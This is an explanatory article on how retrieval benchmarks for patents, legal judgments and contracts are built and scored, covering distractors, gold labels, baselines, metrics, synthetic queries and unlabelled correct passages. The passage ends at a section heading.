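# Designing retrieval benchmarks for language models on professional documents: distractors, gold labels and difficulty

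## What a retrieval benchmark contains and how it is scored

A retrieval benchmark is a set of test questions for systems that search text. Each question comes with a collection of passages and a record of which passage answers it. The score measures how often a system ranks the right passage near the top. Benchmarks for professional documents use patents, court judgments, contracts, medical literature and business reports. They imitate a search by a patent examiner or a lawyer, who needs one particular passage and can do little with another that is merely on the same subject.

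A retrieval benchmark score depends on how the benchmark was built as well as on the system being tested. Chikkamath, Andersson and Endres (2026), in *Evaluating Prior Art Search with Large Language Models*, argue that reported gains in patent search often reflect choices made in building the benchmark rather than better search. To judge whether that is true of a given result, a reader needs to know what a test item contains, what the system must do with it, and how the score is calculated.

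### One test item

A patent application contains numbered claims, each of which states in a single sentence what the applicant wants to protect. An examiner looks for prior art, meaning earlier documents that disclose the invention. Under the legal test, a claim is new over an earlier document if that document leaves at least one feature of the claim undisclosed (Knappich, Hätty and colleagues, 2026, *Is It Novel and Why?*).

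Suppose, in an invented example, that the claim reads: "A drinking bottle with a sensor in its cap that measures the level of the liquid, and a light that flashes when the user has not drunk for a set time." This claim is the query, the text for which a passage must be found. The benchmark might offer these passages:

| Passage | Where it comes from | Role |
|---|---|---|
| "A transducer in the lid of the patient's flask reads the height of the fluid. If the height has not fallen for thirty minutes, the controller pulses an LED." | Patent A, a hospital monitor | Gold passage: the one that counts as correct |
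| "The transducer runs on a coin cell, which staff replace through a hatch in the lid." | Patent A; the examiner cited it against another claim, on a replaceable battery | Silver passage: related, but not fully correct |
| "A sensor in the cap of the drinking bottle measures the liquid level, and a light flashes when the bottle is empty." | Patent B, a sports bottle | Hard negative: a wrong passage chosen for its resemblance |
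| "The roller compacts the asphalt in two passes." | Patent C, road building | Random distractor: a wrong passage drawn without regard to subject |

A distractor is any candidate passage that counts as wrong. The sports-bottle and asphalt-roller passages are both distractors, but they make very different tests. The sports-bottle passage repeats most of the claim but is wrong because its light responds to an empty bottle, not to elapsed time. The gold passage discloses every feature of the claim but shares almost none of its important words. It uses "lid" for "cap", "fluid" for "liquid" and "LED" for "light".

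A single-gold item has exactly one correct passage. Such items are easy to score, but they simplify what professionals do. In the European examination records that Knappich and colleagues collected, examiners cited an average of 11.7 passages against each claim they rejected, or about two per feature. The gold passage also doesn't have to be a paragraph. *LegalBench-RAG* (Pipitone and Houir Alami, 2024) includes a question about whether a promotion agreement between Exact Sciences and Pfizer contains a right of first refusal, and the gold answer is a stretch of about 1,300 characters in the contract file.

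### Three formats

The same query and gold passage can be used in very different tests. In the candidate-list format, the model chooses from a short fixed set. *PANORAMA* (Lim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) presents a claim and five paragraphs from one earlier patent that a US examiner cited. One paragraph is gold, at most one is silver, the rest are distractors, and the model must name a single paragraph. The model has to compare a few texts closely, but the search has already been done. Chikkamath and colleagues object to multiple-choice tests of patent search because a short list removes the need to form a query, rank a large collection and cope with varied vocabulary. However, the format lets a builder control every distractor, which a large collection does not.

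Ranking a corpus means putting a full collection of passages in order for each query. *FormBench* (Venugopal, Olivetti and Welch, 2026) tests systems with 5,459 queries about chemical formulations, each against about a million passages from US patents. The passages are up to 6,000 characters long, so the corpus is far too large for a language model to read in one prompt. A system therefore has to score passages one at a time, mostly with calculations it made before the query arrived.

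In the long-prompt format, the model reads a whole text that contains the gold passage. Knappich and colleagues give the model a claim and one complete earlier patent, on average 116 paragraphs and about 11,700 words long, and the model has to identify the paragraphs that disclose each feature of the claim. The model gets no shortlist of paragraphs, but it is given the right document. It can use the surrounding text, for example to work out what "the material" refers to in a paragraph that never names it.

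Real benchmarks mix these formats. The five-candidate prompts of Lim and colleagues also contain the full text of the cited patent, so the model can look up the context of every candidate. This brings the average prompt to about 12,900 tokens (words or pieces of words). *Novel or Not?* (2026), a paper on patent search by AI agents, treats both the small candidate pool and the single given document as restrictions, since an examiner has to start from a massive collection. That seems to describe the job correctly. The narrower formats are still useful, but they don't provide evidence about how well a model searches a collection.

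Many working systems combine corpus ranking with a prompt, an arrangement known as retrieval-augmented generation. In the usual process, as Pipitone and Houir Alami describe it, the system cuts documents into chunks and stores a numerical representation of each. When a user asks a question, the system finds the k chunks closest to it and places them in the prompt of a language model, which writes the answer. Some systems add a reranking step, in which a second model scores each of the leading chunks against the question and reorders them. If the gold passage is not among the chunks that reach the prompt, the language model has to answer without it, so builders test retrieval separately. Pipitone and Houir Alami, writing about the models of 2024, argue against simply pasting in much more text, because long prompts cost more, slow the answer down and lead models to forget or invent material,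 whereas a short exact passage gives the user a citation to check.

### BM25 and embedding models

BM25 is a formula that scores a passage by the words it shares with the query. Each shared word has a weight, which is higher when fewer passages contain the word. The formula multiplies that weight by tf/(tf + k), where tf is the number of times the word occurs in the passage. With k at 1.2, a common setting for a passage of average length, one occurrence gives 45% of the word's full weight, two give 63% and ten give 89%, so further repetition soon adds little. k is higher for longer passages, since a long text contains more of most words anyway. In the bottle example, BM25 would rank the sports bottle far above the gold passage. The formula needs no training and works in any field. It is a good baseline because it shows how well word overlap alone performs. Chikkamath and colleagues criticise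 recent patent benchmarks for leaving it out, and point out that systems based on BM25 remained highly competitive in CLEF-IP, an older European series of patent search evaluations.

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and is trained to give similar vectors to texts that belong together. The system computes the passage vectors in advance and the query vector when the query arrives, then ranks the passages by closeness, usually the cosine of the angle between two vectors. This can connect "wireless power transfer" with "inductive charging", an example of patent vocabulary from Chikkamath and colleagues that BM25 cannot match because the two terms share no words. But because a single vector represents the whole passage, the one detail that decides the legal question, such as the difference between an empty bottle and thirty minutes without a drink, may barely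 change it.

### Measures and chance levels

Common measures include accuracy, recall@k and mean reciprocal rank (MRR). Accuracy is the share of queries for which the system ranks the gold passage first. Recall@k is the share of correct passages that appear in the top k results, which is either 0 or 1 for an item with a single gold passage. MRR is the average across queries of 1 divided by the gold passage's rank.

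The fourth, nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results), was originally used for graded judgments, where some passages are more relevant than others. *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, a section of the 2008 textbook by Manning, Raghavan and Schütze, defines the contribution of a passage with relevance grade R at position m as (2^R − 1)/log₂(1 + m). The score is the sum of the contributions from the first ten positions, divided by the sum for a perfect ordering. With one gold passage of grade 1, the numerator 2^R − 1 is 1 and the perfect total is 1/log₂(2), also 1, so the score is 1/log₂(1 + rank) if the passage is in the first ten results and zero otherwise.

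Here are three queries for which a system places the gold passage at rank 1, 3 and 12:

| Measure | Rank 1 | Rank 3 | Rank 12 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Recall@10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Recall@100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| nDCG@10 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The same set of results can therefore score anywhere from 0.33 to 1.00. nDCG@10 also drops abruptly, from 0.29 when the gold passage is at rank 10 to zero when it is at rank 11. Very different systems can also have the same average. A system that ranks the gold passage first for half the queries and misses it for the rest scores 0.50, the same as a system that always ranks it third.

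The choice of measure can change which system wins. On the version of FormBench whose distractors come from the same branch of chemistry as the gold passages, Venugopal and colleagues report:

| System | nDCG@10 | MRR | Recall@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.375 | 0.325 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3-Embed, an open embedding model | 0.232 | 0.203 | 0.572 |
| Qwen3-Embed after training on the benchmark's training queries | 0.409 | 0.361 | 0.818 |

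The trained model is better than BM25 at placing the gold passage near the top, but BM25 more often gets it into the first hundred. The trained model is therefore the better choice for a system that passes ten chunks to a language model, while BM25 is better for an examiner who is willing to read a hundred passages and must not miss a relevant one. An nDCG@10 score also depends on which passages receive credit. When Venugopal and colleagues give partial credit for chemically similar passages as well as full credit for the gold one, the BM25 score falls from 0.375 to 0.222.

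A benchmark should also report the score expected from random guessing. With five candidates, guessing is right 20% of the time, and Lim and colleagues got 19.83% in a simulation. On their second score, which gives half credit for a silver passage, guessing gets 27.10. GPT-4o got 63.33 on this score, the highest of the models they tested without extra training on the task. Comparing that with 20% instead of 27.10 would overstate its lead over guessing by seven points. Ranking measures are not very informative for lists this short, because even a random ordering of five passages has an expected MRR of 0.46 and an expected nDCG@10 of 0.59.

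In a corpus of a million passages, a random first choice is right once in a million queries, random recall@10 is one in a hundred thousand, and random nDCG@10 is about 0.000005. Almost any system beats these scores. One commercial embedding model scored 0.009 on the FormBench corpus just described, which is about two thousand times the chance level but only about a fortieth of the BM25 score. BM25 is therefore a more informative baseline than chance for a large corpus, though its score also varies with the size and makeup of the corpus.

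The number of queries matters too. Manning and his co-authors warn in their textbook that one system's scores commonly range from 0.1 to 0.7 across information needs, so a test set has to be large and varied. An accuracy of 56% on 100 items has a margin of error of about ten percentage points at the 95% confidence level. On the 3,402 test items of Lim and colleagues, the margin is under two points if the items are treated as independent, though several claims from the same application are not.

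### What sets specialist texts apart

A patent describes the same idea several times, in the abstract, the description and the claims. Chikkamath and colleagues think drafters do this deliberately to get broad and legally robust coverage. The technical terms mostly stay the same even when the phrasing changes. Knappich and colleagues found terminology within a single patent consistent enough to justify partial credit when a model picks a paragraph whose wording overlaps with one the examiner cited. Passages from the same document as the gold passage will therefore tend to look alike, and some may be correct but unlabelled. Terms vary more between patents, because inventors may change them on purpose to set an invention apart from earlier ones, so the gold passage may look nothing like the query.

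Professional rules also determine relevance. The sports bottle is closer to the claim in subject and wording than the hospital flask, but it does not defeat the claim. Official subject classes cannot replace a judgment on the features. Chikkamath and colleagues note that two patents in the same subgroup may be legally irrelevant to each other, while the decisive document may be in another class.

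Few people can make such judgments, and their time is expensive. The 13,000 annotations in CUAD, a collection of contracts, took more than 40 lawyers a year to produce. Pipitone and Houir Alami put the cost of repeating the work at around $2 million, assuming four reviews of each of 9,283 pages, five to ten minutes per review and $500 an hour. Those assumptions give a range of $1.5 million to $3.1 million, or roughly $120 to $240 per annotation. Because of this cost, most builders look for judgments that professionals have already made in their work, or have a language model write the queries.

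After choosing a format and a measure, a builder has to decide where the queries and gold passages will come from and how to check that no other passage is also correct. The builder then chooses the distractors and the size of the corpus, divides the documents between training and test data, and finally tests whether the score reflects retrieval skill. The order is not strict, because every new batch of distractors may contain another correct passage and the builder has to repeat the check.

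## Where the queries and gold passages come from

A benchmark builder can get queries and gold passages in three ways. Professionals may have already linked the two in their work, as a patent examiner does by citing a paragraph against a claim. Experts can search for the right passage for each query. Or a language model can read a passage and write a question to go with it. These sources differ greatly in price. They also differ in who decided that the passage is correct and in how many words the query shares with the passage, which affects how well BM25 performs.

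### Patent examination records

When a US patent examiner refuses a claim, they send the applicant a letter, called an office action, that gives the legal ground and the evidence. Two grounds depend on earlier documents, namely that the claim is not new (section 102 of the US patent statute) or that it is obvious (section 103). For either ground, the examiner often cites numbered paragraphs of earlier patents. Lim and colleagues built PANORAMA from 8,143 applications with such letters from 2015 to 2024.

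Records like these have two advantages. The examiner made the judgment for a real decision that affected the applicant. The applicant also wrote the claim before the examiner picked the paragraph, so the query's wording does not come from the gold passage.

The letters are free text, so Lim and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the labels in two passes. In the first, the model listed whether the examiner had rejected each claim, on what ground, over which patents and for what reasons. In the second, it collected the cited paragraph numbers and expanded ranges such as "[0011]-[0016]" into individual paragraphs. In one record, about a power cord that detects leakage current, the examiner cited paragraphs 112 to 119 of an earlier patent against claim 1, and paragraphs 120 and 121 against claim 2. For claim 1, any of paragraphs 112 to 119 could be the gold passage, and either 120 or 121 could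 be the silver one.

The paragraph task, PI4PC, turns these records into the five-candidate items described earlier, using paragraphs the examiner never cited as distractors. Each item is built to have one gold passage, even when the examiner cited several. In the power-cord example, the examiner cited eight paragraphs against claim 1, so seven would have to be left off the list. This keeps scoring simple, but the benchmark cannot test whether a model would find all the evidence.

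Seven patent professionals checked the parsing on 100 applications with 1,874 claims, and at least three of them read each letter. Their majority view differed from GPT-4o's output on 141 claims, or 7.5%. Almost all of these errors concerned the legal ground, which does not affect the choice of gold passage. The list of cited patents differed for only 23 claims. However, all three reviewers agreed on every field for only 67.45% of claims, and on the cited patents for 70.38%. Lim and colleagues attribute this disagreement largely to ambiguity in the letters. They report no separate error rate for the paragraph numbers, which is the figure a user of PI4PC would most want, because those numbers determine which passage is gold.

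Lim and colleagues kept 3.9% of the 206,767 records they started with. They dropped many because a file was missing or unreadable, but some of their selection rules also change what the benchmark represents. Every application eventually succeeded without a final rejection, so the hardest disputes are missing. The collection also leaves out journal articles, even where an examiner relied on one. In a post on the dataset's discussion page, a user called sungjae98 looked for such cases in a sister task, where the model decides whether a claim is allowable. Of the 2,287 rejected claims in that task's test set, 39 (1.7%) appear to rest on a document that the model never sees. This is a lower bound, because the search caught only reasons that mention a page, section or column. PI4PC can't have this exact fault, since its gold passages are always patent paragraphs, but anyone who builds a benchmark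 from records will find references to material that is not in the collection.

Half credit for silver passages raises the score for random guessing from about 20 to 27.10, and the size of this gain also indicates how common they are. If a share s of the items contains a silver passage, random guessing scores 20 + 10s on average, with 20 from gold passages and 10s from silver ones at half credit. The simulated gain of 7.27 points therefore implies that about 73% of the items contain a silver passage.

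Subtracting accuracy from the score in the same way shows what kind of mistakes a model makes. GPT-4o scored 63.33 and chose the gold passage in 56.06% of items, so it chose a silver passage in about 14.5% and a never-cited one in about 29%. (Lim and colleagues describe the 56.06 in their main text as a gain over chance, but it is the plain accuracy, and the gain is 36 points.) Silver passages made up a third of GPT-4o's mistakes, compared with the 18% expected if its mistakes had been spread evenly over the wrong candidates. Silver passages are evidently harder to reject than never-cited ones, and some may be nearly as good as the gold one.

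Training on the benchmark's own 64,210 training items lifted three small models above GPT-4o:

| Model | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.61 | 69.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 29.25 | 68.87 |
| EXAONE-3.5-7.8B-Instruct | 44.55 | 65.84 |

Part of this gain probably comes from Llama learning the required answer format, which has nothing to do with patents. Its first score is far below the 27.10 for guessing, and invalid answers score zero. EXAONE's gain of 21 points is better evidence of learning the task, though the model may have learned patterns in how the builders chose the distractors. Lim and colleagues assigned whole applications at random to training (90%), validation (5%) and test (5%), so no application has claims in more than one part. They describe no such rule for the cited patents, so applications in different parts may be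 paired with the same cited patent. The models date from early 2025 at the latest, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

### Citations in court judgments

Judges who rely on an earlier case often cite the exact paragraph. *UK-PRBENCH* (Premasiri and Ranasinghe, 2026) uses these citations to build a benchmark from 64,284 judgments of UK courts and tribunals. The citing paragraph is the query, and the cited paragraph is the gold passage. Pattern-matching rules find the citations, so the method needs no annotators. For each of the 4,403 test queries, a system ranks a pool of 8,739 paragraphs, including hard negatives from the same judgment as the gold passage.

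The method can only use citations to cases in the collection, which has no judgments from European courts and none from the UK's highest court before 2009. Some leading authorities can therefore never be gold passages. Automatic extraction also produces gold passages of odd lengths, ranging from two words to 18,791 in the test set. In the training data, the median gold passage has 152 words and the median hard negative has 105, so length alone helps a model somewhat in telling them apart.

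The task would be much too easy if the query named the case it cites. Premasiri and Ranasinghe therefore replace each citation with a placeholder. In *PILOT-Bench*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) similarly remove the appeal board's own opinion from patent appeals before asking a model to predict the outcome.

Masking removes the name of the case but leaves the sentence around it, and judges often cite a case to restate its rule. In *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) reproduce an example from CLERC, a benchmark of US case law. Next to the masked citation, the query still explains that the offence requires a threatening communication sent through the mail, and the gold passage comes from a case about a man who sent threatening letters. A benchmark builder could also remove direct quotations and statute numbers, but each deletion makes the query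 less like what the judge wrote. A BM25 baseline would show how well the remaining words identify the gold passage, but Premasiri and Ranasinghe tested only embedding models.

UK-PRBENCH has a second version, in which the query and every candidate also include the paragraph before and the paragraph after. The table shows the share of queries for which the model ranked the gold passage first, for five of the models:

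| Model | Untrained, one paragraph | Untrained, three paragraphs | Trained, one paragraph | Trained, three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dinghy-law-4b-v1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| jasper-token-compression-600M | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| nomic-embed-text-v1.5 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

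Without training on the benchmark, all eight embedding models did worse when each candidate covered three paragraphs. One likely reason is that neighbouring candidates overlap. The candidate centred on paragraph 41 covers paragraphs 40 to 42, and the one centred on paragraph 42 covers 41 to 43. If paragraph 41 is the gold passage and both candidates are in the pool, the second counts as wrong even though it contains the cited paragraph.

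After training, several models did better with three paragraphs than with one, but the best single-paragraph model, nomic-embed-text-v1.5, did much worse with three. These results are less certain than the drop for untrained models. Premasiri and Ranasinghe used the same training settings for every model, and the fall of Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B from 0.36 to 0.03 looks more like a failed training run than a property of the task. One row of their results also gives a lower recall@20 than recall@10, which is impossible.

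Premasiri and Ranasinghe give the sizes of the training, development and test sets but do not say whether they kept all the paragraphs of a judgment in one set. Some of the gain from training may therefore come from the model having already seen parts of the test judgments.

### Annotation by experts

Zheng and colleagues object that citation-based benchmarks use paragraphs of judgments as queries, though no one would type such a paragraph into a search system. They built two datasets that start from legal questions instead.

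Bar Exam QA uses multiple-choice questions for the US bar exam, most of which describe a short fictional dispute. For 1,815 questions from a commercial preparation book, the gold passage is the explanation in the answer key. The other 1,195 questions, from past exams, came without explanations, so a law student found a passage for each. The student looked at the correct answer, worked out which rule of law it depended on, and wrote a keyword search for that rule in Westlaw, a legal database, without help from AI. The student then chose a case from the results and marked a short, general statement of the rule. This work took six to nine months. A system has to find the gold passage among about 857,000 passages, most of them paragraphs of recent case law.

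Housing Statute QA has 6,853 questions and draws on an existing database of eviction law. For that database, trained researchers and students had answered questions about each state's law and cited the statutes that supported their answers. Zheng and colleagues turned its multiple-choice questions into yes/no questions, one for each answer option. For example, a question about which types of landlord the law explicitly regulates became five questions, one of them about landlords of floating homes. Each new question kept every statute cited for the original, so the gold passages for the floating-home question could include statutes that concerned only mobile homes.

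Some of the gold labels are therefore too inclusive. Zheng and colleagues report that BM25 retrieves at least one gold statute in the top ten for 40.8% of questions, but all of them for only 18.3%. Reusing old annotations saves work, but someone still has to check them against the new question.

The main difference from citation-based benchmarks is the wording. Zheng and colleagues measured word overlap between each query and its gold passage with TF-IDF vectors. Such a vector assigns a weight to each word in a text, with higher weights for words that are frequent in the text but rare in the collection. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 0 if the texts share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions.

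| Benchmark | Queries | Mean word overlap | BM25 recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar Exam QA | Exam questions | 0.07 | 5.0% |
| Housing Statute QA | Questions on eviction law | 0.09 | 18.3% to 40.8% |
| COLIEE | Canadian judgments | 0.27 | 38.1% |
| CLERC | Extracts from US judgments | 0.26 | 11.8% |
| Natural Questions | General-knowledge questions | 0.27 | 40.4% |
| HotpotQA | General-knowledge questions | 0.26 | 32.7% |

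By this measure, the two citation-based legal benchmarks resemble ordinary question-answering sets, while the questions with expert labels share far fewer words with their gold passages. For example, one bar exam question is a story about a teacher and a private school, and its gold passage states when the Constitution binds private parties.

Other factors besides word overlap affect how hard a benchmark is. CLERC has high overlap but low recall, partly because the system has to find a whole case, most of which may be unrelated to the citation. Its overlap figure is also inflated, because Zheng and colleagues used the paragraph of each case that best matched the query. On the more lenient count, BM25 does as well on Housing Statute QA as on Natural Questions, probably in part because each search covers only one state's statutes.

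A further experiment suggests that Bar Exam QA is difficult largely because the queries lack words used in the gold passages. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write out the legal issue and the rules that might apply, then added this text to the query. BM25's recall@10 rose from 5.0% to 11.3%. A simpler version, in which the model reasoned step by step, raised one embedding model's recall by 7.4 points on Bar Exam QA but by only 1.6 on Natural Questions, and lowered it by 2.8 on HotpotQA. The extra text helped most where the query and the passage shared the least vocabulary.

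Benchmark builders can also reuse existing annotations. Pipitone and Houir Alami built LegalBench-RAG from four annotated collections of contracts and privacy policies, 714 documents in all. In CUAD, for example, lawyers had marked clauses and sorted them into categories. Pipitone and Houir Alami wrote one question for each category and recorded the character positions where each marked clause starts and ends in the original file. They left out categories in which the annotators had been inconsistent about how much text to mark, since a gold passage should contain everything relevant to the question and nothing else.

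A question about a right of first refusal would apply to hundreds of contracts, so each query also has to identify its contract. One query begins, "Consider the Cologuard Promotion Agreement between Exact Sciences Corporation and Pfizer Inc." GPT-4o-mini wrote these descriptions from each document's file name, beginning and end. Pipitone and Houir Alami checked the descriptions by hand and excluded pairs of documents whose descriptions were too similar to distinguish them.

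This makes it clear which contract the query is about, but it also changes the task to identifying a document the user has already named and then finding a clause in it. No query requires information from two documents. A clause in the middle of a long contract may contain neither the title of the agreement nor the full names of the parties, so a system that looks at each chunk separately may be unable to connect it with the first half of the query.

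### Queries that a language model writes

The cheapest method is to give a language model a passage and ask for a question that the passage answers. This works in any field, including those without usable records, and with newly published documents. The builder also knows immediately which passage is gold. *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025), a paper on passages that depend on the rest of their document, describes a training set of 307,241 queries for 232,587 passages, including extra queries written by GPT-4o. The CUAD estimate implies a rough cost of $120 or more per expert annotation, so having experts annotate a set of that size would cost over $36 million.

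The main problem is that the model sees the passage when it writes the query and tends to reuse its words. In the invented bottle example, the gold passage describes a transducer in the lid of a flask that reads the height of the fluid, and an LED that pulses if the height has not fallen for thirty minutes. A model might write the query "How does a transducer in a flask's lid detect that the fluid height has not fallen for thirty minutes?" Eight of the nine content words in this question also appear in the passage. The patent claim from the same example uses "bottle", "cap" and "liquid" instead, and shares no content words with the passage. BM25 would easily find the passage from the question but fail to find it from the claim, though both describe the same device.

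A patent search system has to overcome the gap between the applicant's vocabulary and that of the earlier document. An examiner starts with the applicant's terms and does not yet know which words the earlier document uses. A query written from the gold passage already contains those words. This raises every system's score, but it helps keyword matching most, so it can make BM25 look better than an embedding model that would do better on real queries.

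Zheng and colleagues found that queries that restate the passage have three to four times the word overlap of bar exam and housing questions. They did not test queries written by language models, so their figures do not measure the size of the effect. The chemistry benchmark FormBench also uses synthetic queries, which may explain some of BM25's lead over untrained embedding models there.

The builder can reduce the overlap by telling the model to avoid the passage's terms, or by showing it only a summary in everyday language. The builder can also change the passage after the model has written the query, as *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* does for two of its tasks. Whichever method the builder uses, it makes sense to measure the word overlap and compare it with that of real queries from the same field. If the builder instead discards every query that BM25 answers correctly, BM25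 scores badly by design and is no longer a useful baseline.

Even with lower overlap, no professional has judged the passage relevant. An examiner cares whether a passage discloses every feature of a claim, and a passage can answer a question about a flask without doing so. Records of professional decisions therefore seem the best choice for a test set where they exist, with expert annotation for the kinds of question they don't contain. Synthetic queries are easier to defend as training data. If a test set has to rely on them, even a few hundred queries with expert labels would help to show whether systems rank in the same order on both.

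### Where a passage begins and ends

Patents and judgments often have numbered paragraphs that examiners and judges cite, so the benchmark builder can use them as passages. Contracts and business reports have no such standard unit. Pipitone and Houir Alami avoid choosing one by storing the gold text as character positions. A system can then split the documents in any way, and its score depends on how much of the gold text it returns and how much other text it includes.

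They also used their benchmark to compare plain 500-character chunks with a method that tries to keep paragraphs and sentences whole. In the text, they report that the second method, without reranking, performed best. But in their table, the results for that set-up match those for plain chunks with reranking almost digit for digit, which suggests a mix-up, so the comparison does not settle which method is better.

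A harder case is a passage that makes no sense on its own. *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* gives the example "He became emperor in 1804." A query about Napoleon should retrieve this sentence, but his name appears only in an earlier paragraph. Similarly, in professional documents, a clause may refer to "the Supplier", or a table in an annual report may give figures without the company's name.

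ConTEB is a benchmark built from long documents cut into passages of up to 1,000 characters. Each query is matched with the passage that answers it, but some tasks are designed so that the passage alone doesn't show that it answers the query. In the football and geography tasks, a language model rewrote every passage except the first in each document to remove explicit mentions of the document's subject, which all the queries name. For the insurance task, people wrote 120 questions about a single document. These questions are ambiguous to anyone who doesn't know how the document is organised.

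The table compares nDCG@10 scores for BM25 and three ways of using one embedding model, ModernBERT. In the first, the model embeds each passage separately. In the second, called late chunking, it processes the whole document and then averages the vectors of the words within each passage. The vector for "He became emperor" can then reflect the earlier mention of Napoleon. The third adds training to use this context while still distinguishing passages from the same document.

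| Task | BM25 | Separate passages | Late chunking | Late chunking with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Geography | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Insurance | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Covid-19 research | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Company sustainability reports | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.43 |

Context helps enormously in the first three tasks, but ConTEB designed those tasks to require it. Context hurts in the Covid-19 task, where queries and passages often match on technical medical terms and information from the rest of the document only blurs the match. The sustainability reports are the closest to ordinary business documents, but with only 36 queries, the difference between 0.37 and 0.43 could easily be chance. ConTEB is good evidence that standard systems fail when a passage depends on its document, but much weaker evidence about how often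 that happens in professional collections.

Where documents are cut into passages can create the problem. In another experiment, the authors cut self-contained passages into smaller and smaller pieces. As the pieces shrank, the model that read each piece separately lost accuracy, while the one trained to use context lost much less. Cutting documents into very short passages will therefore make the benchmark harder for some systems than for others. The model that used context also did better when the authors added more documents with nearly the same content, as in a collection of contracts from one template.

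A benchmark builder can handle a passage that depends on its document in several ways. Dropping the passage makes the benchmark cleaner but easier than real work. Adding the neighbouring paragraphs supplies some context, but it creates the overlapping candidates seen in UK-PRBENCH, and the missing name may be fifty pages away. Putting the document title and section heading before each passage takes little work and is often enough. A language model can also write a short introduction for each passage. On the football, geography and insurance tasks, these introductions worked about as well as late chunking or better, but preparing the documents took over a hundred times as long.

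All of these except dropping the passage give every system the same help, so the benchmark no longer tests whether a system can find the context. To test that, the builder can leave the passage unchanged and supply the full document with it, as PI4PC does by including the whole cited patent in the prompt. It is worth first having an expert read a sample of gold passages without their documents. If the expert can't tell that a passage answers its query, a system that sees only that passage can't be expected to either.

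## Checking that only the gold passage is correct

Scoring an item with a single gold passage assumes that the gold passage answers the query and that no other candidate passage does. If the gold passage is a poor answer, a good system loses a point for ignoring it. A system can also lose a point for finding a correct passage that isn't labelled as gold. Researchers call such a passage a false negative, but "unlabelled correct passage" is a clearer name because in most cases nobody has checked the passage and judged it wrong.

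An expert can read all four distractors in a list of five candidates and confirm that they are wrong. Nobody can read every passage in a corpus of a million, so the benchmark counts all but the gold passage as wrong by default.

### What one extra correct passage does to the score

Suppose that 20% of the items in a candidate-list test contain one unlabelled passage that is as good as the gold one. A perfect reader gets the other 80% of items right. On the affected items, it has no reason to prefer either passage, so it picks one at random and is marked correct half the time. Its expected accuracy is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.5, or 90%. More generally, if a share q of the items each contain m such passages, the maximum expected accuracy is 1 − q × m/(m + 1). With two extra passages in each affected item, the maximum falls to 86.7%.

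Ranking measures are less affected. If these items each have one extra correct passage, a perfect ranker is equally likely to put the gold passage first or second, so the highest expected scores are 0.95 for MRR and 0.96 for nDCG@10. Recall@10 stays at 1.

A lower ceiling can change the ranking of systems if they differ in which correct passage they prefer. It would do little harm if every system lost the same proportion of its score. A system that finds a correct passage for 60% of items would then score 54%, and the ranking would stay the same. Suppose instead that the builder found the gold passages by keyword search. System A always finds a correct passage and chooses at random between equally good ones, so it scores 90%. System B finds a correct passage for only 93% of items, but it relies on shared words and so always picks the labelled one. It therefore scores 93% and ranks above System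 A, which is the better system.

### What patent examiners cite and what they leave out

Both assumptions fail in patent records. Knappich and colleagues built the FiNE-Patents dataset of 3,658 claims from European examination records. For rejected claims, it links features of the claim to the paragraphs that the examiner cited. The average claim has 6.2 features, and examiners gave references for 4.5 of them. A paragraph that discloses the sensor in a bottle cap may not mention the light. For many claims, no single paragraph answers the whole query, and the cited passages are parts of one answer rather than alternative answers. A benchmark builder who wants one gold passage would do better to use a single feature as the query.

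The accuracy of gold labels also depends on which record they come from. A European examiner writes a search report, which lists relevant documents and passages in a standard form, and an opinion, which explains the objections feature by feature. Earlier datasets used the search reports because reports are easy to process in bulk. Knappich and colleagues found that only 19% of the passages cited in the reports also appear in the opinions they parsed. One reason is that a report often groups the passages for several claims together. Another is that examiners merge ranges for brevity, writing "10-20" in the report where the opinion cites paragraphs 10 to 13, 16 to 18 and 20. Labels taken from that report would include paragraphs 14, 15 and 19, which the examiner did not rely on.

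The opinions have the opposite fault of sometimes omitting correct passages, because an examiner needs only enough evidence to reject a claim and has little reason to list every paragraph that discloses a feature. Knappich and colleagues warn that although a citation is good evidence of disclosure, an uncited paragraph may also disclose the feature. A benchmark that uses uncited paragraphs of the same patent as distractors may therefore mark correct passages as wrong. This includes PI4PC, whose half credit for silver passages covers only paragraphs cited against another claim.

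They give partial credit with a score based on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed, and compares its length with that of each text. "The sensor in the cap measures the level" and "a sensor in the lid measures the level" have eight words each and share six in order, so their ROUGE-L is 0.75. Precision is the average, over the paragraphs the system returns, of each one's highest ROUGE-L with any cited paragraph. Recall is the average, over the cited paragraphs, of each one's highest ROUGE-L with any returned paragraph. F1 combines precision and recall into one number.

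| Method | Strict F1 | F1 with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Random paragraphs | 7.9 | 34.4 |
| Word overlap between feature and paragraph | 13.6 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 embedding model (8B) | 17.4 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, reading the patent once per feature | 27.4 | 55.1 |

Partial credit raises the score of random choice by more than 26 points, because any two paragraphs of one patent share many words. It also puts the word-overlap method ahead of the embedding model, possibly because both the method and the score reward shared wording. It doesn't show whether an uncited paragraph discloses the feature, and a paragraph that differs from the cited one only in the decisive detail would get nearly full credit. It seems best to report the partial-credit score beside the strict score and to give the random baseline for both.

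### How many correct passages benchmarks miss

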